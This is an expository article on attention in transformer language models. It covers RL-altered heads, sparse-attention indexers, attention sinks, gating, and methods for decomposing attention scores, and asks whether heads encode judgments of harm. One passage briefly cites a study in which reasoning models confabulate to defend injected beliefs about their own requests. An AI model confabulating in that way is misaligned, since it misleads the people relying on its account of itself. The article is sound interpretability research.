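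Here, what a few heads attend to clearly affects the model's state. To test whether reinforcement learning worked through the same heads, Zhu and colleagues ran the original model on fixed responses, replacing one head's output at a time with the output of the same head in the trained model. Replacing the output of one head in layer 18, which gives a quarter of its attention to the empty block, reproduced 44 per cent of the shift caused by training. The figure was the same on 60 responses not used to choose the head. At all three model sizes, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5 per cent that attended to the block most.

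Reinforcement learning may have reduced these heads' attention to the block, or it may have changed what they copy from it and left the scores alone. A head's output depends on both its attention weights and the content it copies. In another experiment in the paper, Zhu and colleagues kept only the changes to queries, keys, value vectors and the first matrices of the feed-forward layers. About 64 per cent of the improvement in accuracy remained, but this doesn't settle the question either, because those changes affect both scoring and copying. Comparing the heads' attention weights on the block before and after training would be more direct.

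The study also shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen something the evaluator never asked for, because it strengthens whatever sets rewarded responses apart. When the original model answered the same question several times, its correct answers resembled reasoning mode slightly more than its wrong ones, by about 3 percentile points. A single training step based on the actual rewards moved the model towards reasoning mode, and a step with the advantages shuffled within each group moved it slightly away. In the same way, an evaluator who rewards compassionate answers might train a model to attend to emotional wording, if the compassionate answers in the sample happened to rely on it.

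### Heads that take on new work

Reinforcement learning may involve different heads from other kinds of post-training. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used circuit analysis, which estimates how strongly each connection between a model's components affects its output and keeps the strongest ones as a "circuit". They call a head emergent if it is in the circuit after post-training but wasn't before. The head already existed, but its role in the task changed.

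Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in two ways and mapped its circuits on competition mathematics every 100 steps. When the model learned to reproduce written-out solutions, many heads joined the circuit, about half of them by step 100, and most stayed. Under GRPO, fewer heads joined, many later dropped out, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. One possible reason is that GRPO's advantage compares a response with others from the same model. A head that supports an above-average answer early in training may later support answers that are only average, in which case training no longer reinforces it.

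A head that joins a circuit isn't necessarily useful. Park and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Switching off selected emergent heads lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem in 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off emergent heads raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. They suggest that some of these heads interfere with the model's reasoning.

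Their method also identifies heads by the effect of their outputs, so it cannot show whether post-training changed which tokens a head attends to. HIPO's half a percentage point is therefore the only direct measurement of changed attention weights among the three studies. It fits with findings, discussed later, that heads behave similarly before and after instruction tuning. The three studies rewarded following instructions, being useful and getting mathematics right, and none rewarded a moral preference.

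### Copying existing attention

Some recent models contain a separate scorer that decides which tokens the attention heads may read at all, and this scorer learns by imitation. Its purpose is to save computation. In ordinary attention, every token is compared with all earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a cheaper scorer, the lightning indexer, which gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

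I_t,s = Σ_j w_t,j · ReLU(q_t,j · k_s)

The sum runs over a small number of indexer heads. Each head j has its own query q_t,j for the current token, and all heads share one key k_s for the earlier token. ReLU replaces a negative dot product with zero, so a poor match adds nothing to the score. The factor w_t,j, which the indexer computes from the current token, determines how much each head counts. If two heads have dot products of 4 and −3 and factors of 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 2. Unlike attention weights, these factors could be negative under this formula, in which case a match would lower the earlier token's score.

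The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the ordinary attention heads divide their weights among those. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the model keeps about 1.6 per cent.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model that used full attention. During a warm-up of 1,000 steps, it froze everything except the indexer. For each position, it added up the attention of all the heads in the layer and rescaled the total to one, which gave every earlier token a target share p_s. The indexer's own shares, b_s, come from a softmax over its scores. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

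L = Σ_s p_s log(p_s / b_s)

The loss is zero when the two sets match, and its gradient for a single index score is b_s − p_s, where b_s is the share the indexer gives the token and p_s is the share the attention heads together give it. If the heads give a token 0.24 and the indexer gives it 0.10, the gradient is −0.14 and training raises the index score. This update depends on how much attention the heads already give the token, and the calculation doesn't include the next word or a reward.

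In a second stage of 15,000 steps, DeepSeek switched the selection on and trained the whole model. The main model learned only from next-token prediction, and the indexer learned only from imitating the main model's attention. Post-training then used the same sparse attention. A preference that evaluators reward would presumably reach the indexer only indirectly, by first changing the attention that the indexer copies.

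### What the indexer leaves out

A token that the indexer does not select gets a weight of exactly zero, so it has no direct influence on the current position in that layer. It can still have an indirect influence if a selected token picked up information about it in an earlier layer. Another layer may also select it, but neighbouring layers often leave out the same tokens. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers shared 70 to 100 per cent of their selected tokens in a 30-billion-parameter model with the same type of indexer. The paper also reports that the design is used outside DeepSeek's models, in the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.

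Excluding a token also limits what the model can learn from it. The gradient for an attention score is proportional to the attention weight, so when the weight is zero, the heads get no training signal to read the token, even if it would have helped. In the second stage, DeepSeek's imitation loss covers only the selected tokens, so the indexer gets no direct correction for the others either. The indexer can select an excluded token again only if training on other tokens changes its parameters. The warm-up, which compares the indexer with full attention over the whole text, may therefore have a lasting effect on what the model can learn to attend to.

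This would not matter for the one-page accident report, which has far fewer than 2,048 tokens. But in a 300-page inquiry file, the sentence about the broken spine might not be among the tokens selected.

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, examined which tokens an indexer of this type selects. Their version always keeps the first 16 tokens and the most recent 1,024, and the indexer chooses which others to keep. They gave the model 78 nearly identical lines, each pairing a random key with a random identifier, and asked for the identifier that belonged to one key. In one layer, the indexer selected 58 per cent of the tokens in the line containing that key, compared with an average of 22 per cent across all lines. Within that line, it selected the key and the identifier more often than most of the standard wording around them. These figures come from a single text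 of about 6,000 tokens, so they illustrate what the indexer can do but don't establish how reliably it does it.

Zan and colleagues also compared the selection with full attention in four layers of the same model. On average, only 56 to 66 per cent of the selected tokens were among the 2,048 that full attention weighted most, yet the selection covered 95 to 98 per cent of the total attention weight. The indexer found the few tokens with large weights but was much less accurate about those with small ones. If the heads gave only a small weight to the tokens describing a harm, those tokens would be among the most likely to be left out.

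The line to be found in this experiment was relevant because the question contained its key, so finding it doesn't show whether an indexer would favour a sentence about a death over one about parking. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Zan and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues assess their systems by speed, benchmark results and similar measures of quality, and none of them reports a test for value-laden selection. To test for it, researchers could place one of two sentences in a long file, "The foreman died in March" or "The foreman retired in March", and ask a question that concerns neither. They could then count how often the indexer selects each sentence, and run full attention on the same file to see whether its heads favour the same one.

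## Why a large attention weight does not show that an input matters

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For a review containing the words "what a waste of time", the model predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive, and its attention weights highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed, searched for other weights that would give the same prediction, and found a set that highlighted "was" instead. Shuffling the original weights at random among the words typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. The prediction therefore depended little on the original weights, which many researchers in 2019 would have taken as its explanation.

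The models in this experiment were mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer at the end. That layer averages the hidden states of all the words, and the model turns the average into one number. Let z_j stand for how strongly the hidden state at word j pushes that number towards "positive". The prediction then depends only on Σ_j a_j z_j. If each weight changes by a small amount d_j, the weights still add up to one and the prediction stays the same whenever

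Σ_j d_j = 0 and Σ_j d_j z_j = 0.

The reviews in this dataset average 179 tokens, so these two conditions leave 177 independent ways to change the weights in a review of average length. In the simplest case, two words have the same effect on the output per unit of weight, so moving weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged.

Jain and Wallace also deleted each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. They ranked the words by this change and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention weight, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.3 for film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

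### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but not their search for other weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute them. Because so many weights feed into a single number, Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that alternatives existed. They also argued that a weighting can explain a prediction without being the only possible explanation.

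Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete rival models, with a loss that favoured the same predictions as the original model but different attention weights. They found such rivals, though the weights differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's had. They then used each model's attention weights, held fixed, in a simpler network that processes every word separately, and trained that network on the same task. They argued that if the rival weights were equally good explanations, those weights should help the simpler network as much as the original ones did. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores, which measure accuracy by counting both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

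| Weights supplied | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on all four tasks, so they contain some information about which words are useful. The rival weights did much worse on three tasks but just as well on anaemia, so the anaemia result doesn't settle which of the two explanations is right. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training rivals in the same way did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Alternative weights may be rarer when the output is more complex, although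 failing to find them doesn't prove that there are none.

Neither side showed that a word with a large weight decided the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter found tasks where the weights hardly mattered. On news articles, a full model scored 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned weights. All these models had one attention layer, whereas a large language model has hundreds of heads, and a word that one head ignores can affect the output through another.

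### The same weights under two tests

In recent work on language models, how well attention weights identify the inputs that matter depends on the model, the task and the test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, studied seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers, kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the most weight, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated the measurement with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the high-attention set beats, so a win rate of 50 per cent means that attention does no better than chance.

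Basu and Chakraborty removed the other 80 per cent of the text either by deleting its tokens or by replacing them with tokens from other texts. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and an empty text scores 0.50. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the score is 0.72, which preserves 79 per cent of the difference between those two scores. If unrelated words fill the gaps, the score is 0.61, which preserves 39 per cent. The win rate drops from 92 to 68.

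| Model and task | Win rate, rest deleted | Win rate, rest replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B, does one sentence follow from another? | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same task | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, full film reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| GPT-2, full film reviews | 44.0 | 38.3 |

For Qwen, attention picks out tokens the prediction depends on by both tests, deletion and replacement. For Llama 3.2 on the same task, attention does very well on one test and worse than random on the other. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55 as positive evidence, and by that standard the two tests gave different results in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. Attention did worse than random selection in four of the 28 combinations under deletion and in seven under replacement. Rewording the prompt can matter as much. GPT-2's win rate on film review sentences ranged from 43 to 73 across five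 phrasings.

The comparison with human judgment is more troubling for anyone looking for values in attention. People had marked the words that justified the right answer in the sentence task. In three models, Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between how well the highlighted words matched these marks and how well the highlighted words did in the deletion and replacement tests, though there were too few examples to rule out a weak correlation. If an attention map of the scaffolding report highlights "broke his spine", it matches what a reader would consider important, but that is no reason to think the summary depended on those words.

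Averaging over every head may hide individual heads whose weights are more informative. It also mixes in heads that were doing nothing at all.

### Weight that has to go somewhere

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads. Such attention sinks may arise because a head's weights must add up to one. For example, a head that has learned to link pronouns to names has nothing useful to add when the current token is a comma. It must still assign its weight somewhere, so it can give nearly all of it to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Researchers call this a "no operation", after the computer instruction that does nothing.

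Suppose the head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token, whose value vector has a length of 0.01, and the remaining 0.1 to "poison", whose value vector has a length of 1.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| poison | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

"Poison" has a ninth of the first token's weight but contributes eleven times as much to the head's output. The sink still affects the output: because it takes most of the weight, the output is only about a tenth as long as it would be with all the weight on "poison".

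Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a dominant sink can silence a head only if its value vector is short. Say the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. The sink's contribution equals the output minus what the other tokens contribute, so its length is at most δ + εV. Dividing by the sink's weight gives

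‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

If the sink receives 99 per cent of the weight, V = 1 and δ = 0.01, then the sink's value vector has a length of at most about 0.02.

This gives a way to check the "no operation" account, and Fesser and colleagues found that the account covers only some sinks. They examined image models, whose tokens are small patches of a picture. In the largest version of DINOv2, some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, mostly in the early and middle layers. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length, and the heads added nearly the same vector to every position, which Fesser and colleagues call "broadcast". Although both kinds look the same on an attention map, setting the value vector to zero made little difference for the short-vector sinks, while removing a broadcast sink's contribution changed the model's final description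 of the image.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it contributes little for the weight it gets, whereas Fesser and colleagues go by the weight alone, so their sinks can contribute a lot. Researchers also disagree about what sinks do in language models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that sinks adjust the output of different heads and bias some heads towards nearby words, which helps with local sentence structure. They were able to suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues also think sinks have a function. They found that weakening sinks moderately in existing models improved performance, but they advise against removing them entirely. Perhaps a model that has learned to use sinks depends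 on them, while a model with a different design can work without them.

### What a gate changes

If heads use sinks to do nothing, they should use sinks less when they have an alternative, such as a gate. A learned gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes separately at each position, so the model can shut the head off regardless of where it attends.

Shen and Shen (2026), in *Gated Sparse Attention*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without gates on the value vectors and head outputs. The first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention in the standard model and 4.8 per cent in the gated one, which also predicted text slightly better. This fits the "no operation" account well, since most of the first token's attention moved elsewhere without making predictions worse. But it doesn't exclude the wider accounts. In the image models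 of Fesser and colleagues, gating removed the sinks with short value vectors but increased the number of broadcast sinks.

Gates make attention maps look more sensible, but they add another reason an input's weight can differ from its contribution. The gates in Shen and Shen's model averaged about 0.12. A head could give "poison" a weight of 0.8 while the gate lets almost none of the result through. Shen and Shen report that Qwen3-Next already uses gated attention, so anyone inspecting such a model has to read the gates along with the weights.

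### What a position contains

An attention weight applies to a position in the text, but the head copies from the hidden state at that position, which may hold something other than the word printed there. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) found that after a change to a model's internal activity, heads that normally copy a name still gave the true name 100 to 120 per cent of their usual attention but wrote a different one. The query-key part worked as usual, so the change in output could not be detected from the weights alone.

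In ordinary use, hidden states also contain information from other words. In the sentence "The foreman did not die," the position of "die" can attend to "not" in an early layer, and its hidden state may then represent survival. If a head in a later layer gives that position a weight of 0.7, an attention map will suggest a focus on death, although the head may be copying the information that the foreman survived.

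Jain and Wallace's results suggest that this mixing makes attention a poorer guide to a word's importance. They compared their recurrent networks, in which each hidden state draws on the surrounding words, with simpler models that process each word separately before the attention layer. This time they estimated a word's importance from how sensitive the prediction was to a small change in it. For film reviews, the correlation between attention and importance was about 0.65 in the simpler models and 0.37 in the recurrent ones. For the newsgroup posts, it fell from about 0.65 to roughly 0.1. The two designs also differ in other ways, so mixing may not explain the whole drop. Attention weights still carry some information about importance after mixing, since Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler network did better with weights from a recurrent one.

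A position's hidden state can also lose nearly all the information specific to its word. Shi and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, which has no special start token, so the first token is whatever the text begins with. At one early layer, the first token's hidden state becomes hundreds of times larger, and after that it is almost the same for every text. Sun and colleagues describe such near-constant states as acting like extra model parameters. If a prompt begins with "Murder", many heads may give that position a large weight even though its hidden state in the middle layers contains almost no information about murder. An experimenter testing whether a model gives extra weight to morally serious words should therefore not put those words first in the prompt.

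### Measuring the contribution

The simplest correction takes the length of the copied content into account. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes replacing the weight a with

‖a f(x)‖,

where f(x) is the token's vector after the value and output matrices, and the bars stand for length. This norm-weighted attention is the calculation in the table for "poison", except that it also includes the output matrix. It would expose a "no operation" sink immediately.

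But the norm-weighted score measures only a contribution's length, not its direction. If one token contributes (0.5, 0) and another contributes (−0.5, 0), each scores 0.5 even though their sum is zero. A long contribution may also point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. Like the plain weight, the score describes a position and doesn't show which earlier word supplied the content there.

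Value zeroing tests a token's contribution by setting its value vector to zero, leaving all the attention weights unchanged, and measuring how far the hidden states at other positions move. Deleting the word, as Jain and Wallace did, also changes the other words' hidden states and weights, so it is harder to tell what caused the effect. Value zeroing is also narrower than ablating a whole head, the usual test for heads that researchers believe carry safety behaviour. It can still miss information that reached other positions in an earlier layer, and it doesn't explain why the token got its attention score, which requires breaking the score into its components.

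Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, go further and train a model to make the distinction itself. A passage can resemble a question without supporting the answer, so they let attention decide how much to read from each item and add a gate that decides how much of it may reach the prediction. The combined output is

o_i = Σ_j p_ij a_ij v_j,

where p_ij, which they call permission, lies between 0.05 and 1 and depends on both the query and the item's key. The products p_ij a_ij don't have to add up to one. Suppose a passage that merely resembles the question has a weight of 0.6 and a permission of 0.5, and the passage with the answer has 0.4 and 0.9. They then count for 0.30 and 0.36, so their order is reversed, and the remaining 0.34 goes to neither.

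The gate and the attention score both learn from the loss, without labels for which passages are good, but their gradients differ. The gradient for a score is a_ij g_i·(v_j − o_i), which depends on how a token's value vector differs from the head's current output. The gradient for a permission is proportional to a_ij g_i·v_j. It has no o_i term because one item's permission can rise without lowering another's.

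On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on particular supporting passages, the gate's average permission was 0.89 for supporting passages, 0.51 for misleading ones chosen to be difficult, and 0.47 for random ones. The gate had learned this distinction without being given it directly. The effect on results was small. The model picked an unsupported passage 22.2 per cent of the time, compared with 22.7 per cent when the same connection had no gate. Yu and Ha found that gains varied across five kinds of task and were sometimes negative.

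"Permission" and "warrant" sound like judgments, but in these experiments they measure only usefulness for the task.

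## Taking the attention score apart

To explain why a head gave a token a high attention score, a researcher has to examine the score itself, because value zeroing and similar tests don't explain it. The score is a sum of smaller terms, one of which favours certain tokens regardless of the query at the current position. If a head had a fixed priority, such as a general tendency to attend to tokens about injuries, it would show up in that term.

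### Four terms in one score

We can combine a head's query matrix, its key matrix and the division by √d_k into a single matrix, W. If x_i is the hidden state at the position that is reading and x_j is the hidden state at a token it could read, the score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W x_j.

Mathematicians call this a bilinear form. Its useful property is that if a hidden state is the sum of two parts, the score is the sum of what each part would have scored alone. (Most current models rescale the hidden states before this step, in which case x stands for the rescaled version.)

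Let μ be the average hidden state at this layer over a large collection of texts. Each hidden state is then the average plus a remainder, so x_i = μ + r_i and x_j = μ + r_j. Multiplying out gives

s_ij = μᵀWμ + r_iᵀWμ + μᵀWr_j + r_iᵀWr_j.

| Term | Depends on | Effect on the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| μᵀWμ | neither token | none |
| r_iᵀWμ | the reading position | none |
| μᵀWr_j, the standing term | the token it could read | favours the same tokens from every position |
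| r_iᵀWr_j, the specific term | both | favours tokens that match what this position is looking for |

The terms μᵀWμ and r_iᵀWμ don't affect the attention weights because they are the same for every token the position can attend to, and the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

Suppose a model is answering an insurer's question about the cost of the scaffolding collapse, and one of its heads can attend to only two words, "spine" and "budget". The numbers in this example are made up.

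| Token | Standing term | Specific term | Sum | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spine | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| budget | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The question matches "budget" better than "spine", so the specific terms alone would give "budget" 0.65 of the weight. Adding the standing term puts "spine" ahead. A closer match between "budget" and the question could reverse the order again. If the specific term for "budget" were 1.8, the weight on "spine" would fall to 0.35.

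Token position and the choice of texts both affect how to read a standing term. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. W then varies with the distance between the two tokens, so μᵀWμ and r_iᵀWμ no longer cancel and instead produce a preference for certain distances, such as for the previous word. A standing preference is also always relative to the texts used to compute the average at the reading position. If a researcher averages over accident reports alone, part of the specific term moves into the standing term, although the total score stays the same.

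The lightning indexer in DeepSeek-V3.2 also scores tokens by dot products, but it applies a ReLU to those products, so its scores don't split up exactly this way.

### Priority or frequency

The standing term is the natural place to look for a fixed priority because it stays the same whether the reading position is in a recipe, a contract or a reply to an insurer. Within a single head, it is the closest thing to what Archer calls a standing view of what matters. A preference for injuries that appeared only when someone asked about injuries would be in the specific term, and might only reflect relevance to the question.

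But training would also produce a high standing term for any kind of word that is useful to read from many positions. Imagine that training adjusted W directly. (It really adjusts the query and key matrices separately, so this is an approximation.) To correct the score s_ij, it would add some multiple c of x_i x_jᵀ to W. For a token with remainder r, this changes the standing term by

c (μ·x_i)(x_j·r).

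The factor μ·x_i averages to the squared length of μ, which is positive. Corrections from very different reading positions therefore tend to push a word's standing term in the same direction, as long as reading the word helped each time. The standing term of "spine" comes to reflect how useful "spine" and similar words were to read in general.

This usefulness could have little to do with harm. "Spine" is rarer than "budget" in business reports, and a rare word is often more useful for predicting what comes next, so a head that favours rare words would also favour "spine". Attention sinks draw weight from nearly every position and probably have some of the largest standing terms. A researcher who finds a high standing term for injuries would still have to compare words that are equally rare and equally useful for prediction but differ in how much harm they describe.

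### Scores as pairs of features

A standing term is a single number, so it doesn't show which property of a word produced it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split the score more finely in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They worked at Anthropic and studied one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Kamath and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of each layer. The autoencoder represents a hidden state as a sum of features, a fixed bias, and an error, which is the part it fails to reconstruct. Because the attention score is bilinear, it can then be written as a sum of terms. Each term pairs one component (a feature, the bias or the error) at the reading position with one at the token it could read. If 50 features were active at each position, there would be 2,500 pairs of features. The researchers sort the terms by size and read the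 largest first.

Some of these terms pair the bias at the reading position with a feature of the other token. The bias is the same everywhere, so these terms act much like the standing term, although the bias may differ from the average hidden state.

Next, to find which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of one feature's effect on a feature at a later token goes through each head. A head's share depends on its attention weight and on how well its output-value part turns the earlier feature into the later one. They then explain the attention scores of the heads with large shares, and test the explanation by strengthening or weakening particular features and checking how the attention and the answer change.

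One test used a quiz question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and the model answered B. In the heads responsible, one group of terms paired features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question with a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, and another group paired the bias with that same feature. Kamath and colleagues conclude that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to one of the wrong options changed the model's answer.

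The bias is therefore a standing preference for something that is good by a recognised standard, which in Watzl's terms is epistemic rather than moral. Prediction alone could also explain the preference, since texts that ask a question often go on to repeat the right answer. On another prompt, the bias similarly favoured names.

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. Two sets of heads linked the colour to the word "banana". Pairing yellow with banana raised the scores of one set, which they call concordance heads, and lowered those of the other, the discordance heads. Pairing red with banana did the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one at the reading position, attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also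 distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A head's score can therefore depend on whether a statement fits its subject, a property more abstract than any single word.

The method showed the heads responding to the model's assessment that 1945 was correct, but it couldn't explain how the model had made that assessment. The relevant influences from other tokens ended up in the error terms.

### One head across many texts

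A head that picks out correct answers in a quiz may do something else in ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking this. The tool displays a head's attention over a large collection of texts, groups the head's queries, keys and outputs by similarity, and lists the feature pairs that contribute to any score. Luger, Kamath and colleagues used it on several heads in the same model, including the one that selects quiz answers.

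None of the texts that activated this head most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. In the examples that Luger and colleagues analysed, which included a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, the head attended to content that the model had already marked as relevant and copied it. The marks differed between kinds of text. The "correct answer" feature and its counterparts in other texts point in nearly unrelated directions in the hidden states, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general behaviour, though they examined only a handful of examples and had no description of that behaviour precise enough to test.

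If they are right, this head almost literally has a relevance function, but earlier layers work out what is relevant and the head responds to their result. Its scores could look the same whether those layers had marked a passage as the right answer, a surprise or a grave harm. A researcher looking for a value judgment would have to trace the mark back to whatever produced it.

Other heads do several unrelated things. One head in an early layer links the two parts of a year such as 1776 (which the model splits into "1" and "776"), the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. A standing term for this head would mix unrelated preferences. A list of feature pairs can also explain particular scores correctly but give the wrong general rule. The pairs for individual years suggested that this head handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one,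 it attended strongly only up to 1986.

Another head attends more to things that don't belong. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each say five cities are in the same country, when one of them is not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. In the hidden states, a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the query and key matrices are applied, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for foreign ones. The head picks out the foreign city by lowering the scores of the cities that belong. If a head did the same with topics, it could give the broken spine extra weight just because the rest of the page is about money.

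In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head that picks out odd cities gave 0.87 of its weight to the word "a" when reading from "Ivory", the start of "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

### Testing for a chosen property

A sparse autoencoder may not have learned a feature for the property a researcher is interested in. The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a sparse autoencoder. It starts from a property the researcher chooses and looks for the part of the queries and keys that responds to it.

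For each query q, the researcher collects a key k⁺ that matches it in the chosen property and a key k⁻ that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Multiplying every entry of the query by every entry of the key gives a table of products, the matrix qkᵀ. The researcher averages these tables over many examples, separately for matches and mismatches, and subtracts:

ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ].

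Suppose queries and keys have only two entries. The first is +1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is random. The product of the first entries is 1 for matches and −1 for mismatches, while the other products average zero in both cases. Subtracting the mismatch averages from the match averages leaves 2 for the first entries and zeros elsewhere, which isolates the entry that carries the category. The diagonal of ΔC sums to the average difference in dot product between matches and mismatches, which shows how much the property raises the score.

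In a real head, a property rarely occupies a single entry. Lee and colleagues therefore apply singular value decomposition, which breaks ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, in order of strength. The property's rank is the number of pairs needed to capture 99 per cent of the sum of ΔC's squared entries. They first tested the method on small attention heads they had trained on artificial data with two known properties. It recovered the correct ranks when a head had enough dimensions to keep the properties apart. When a head had too few dimensions, it stored the properties in overlapping directions and the method failed to separate them.

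Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Some of its attention heads pick out the members of a requested category from a list, such as all the fruits. Each of five categories had rank 1, so a single pair of directions captured it. To test these directions, Lee and colleagues took two tokens, such as a fruit and an animal, and swapped the part of their keys that lay along the relevant direction. Attention shifted towards the token that now had the "fruit" part, and swapping along random directions had much less effect. Some of the attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use something the method missed.

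Lee and colleagues also split individual attention scores into parts. In prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about the jam, some heads find the box partly by the order in which the items appear and partly by the word "jam". Order took up two or three dimensions and word identity nine or ten. They could then write each score as an order part, a word part and a remainder. In their example, the remainder was not negligible. The order part also gave some support to the wrong box, an error that is easy to miss in the final attention weights.

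The same approach could test for harm, with descriptions of severe injuries as one set of keys and descriptions of minor injuries as the other. It would need one change to isolate a standing preference. Lee and colleagues don't subtract the average query, so a head's general liking for a category and its response to a request for that category can end up in the same matrix. If q̄ is the average query over texts of all kinds, the matrix splits into

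ΔC = q̄ E[k⁺ − k⁻]ᵀ + E[(q − q̄)(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ].

The part with q̄ on its own is the standing preference, and the rest depends on what the position is looking for.

The researcher has to choose the property in advance, but the method finds whatever separates the two sets of keys. If the severe injuries are also described in longer or rarer words, the direction may reflect vocabulary rather than severity.

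### Splitting the parameters

The methods of Kamath and Lee describe hidden states, queries and keys, which change with every text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each fixed matrix into a sum of subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output.

Any matrix can be split like this in countless ways, so the method needs a way to choose one. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. Training then switches off the other pieces, fully or partly, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the model's output as much as possible. It adjusts the pieces to keep the output close to the original, with a penalty for needing many pieces at once. The result is a list of pieces and the tokens where each one matters.

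Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs 205 on average at each token. The second attention layer has 15 active pieces for queries and 48 for keys, giving 720 possible pairs. Each attention score in that layer is the sum of the contributions from these pairs, plus a contribution from the small part of the matrices that the pieces don't capture.

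One query piece in this layer matters at 96.7 per cent of tokens, so its effect on attention is close to a standing preference. Bushnaq and colleagues found that it interacts strongly with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and". In most of the layer's heads, the two pieces together direct attention to the boundaries between phrases. This preference for commas and line breaks may be the clearest standing preference in any of these experiments, and it probably helps with tasks such as closing brackets.

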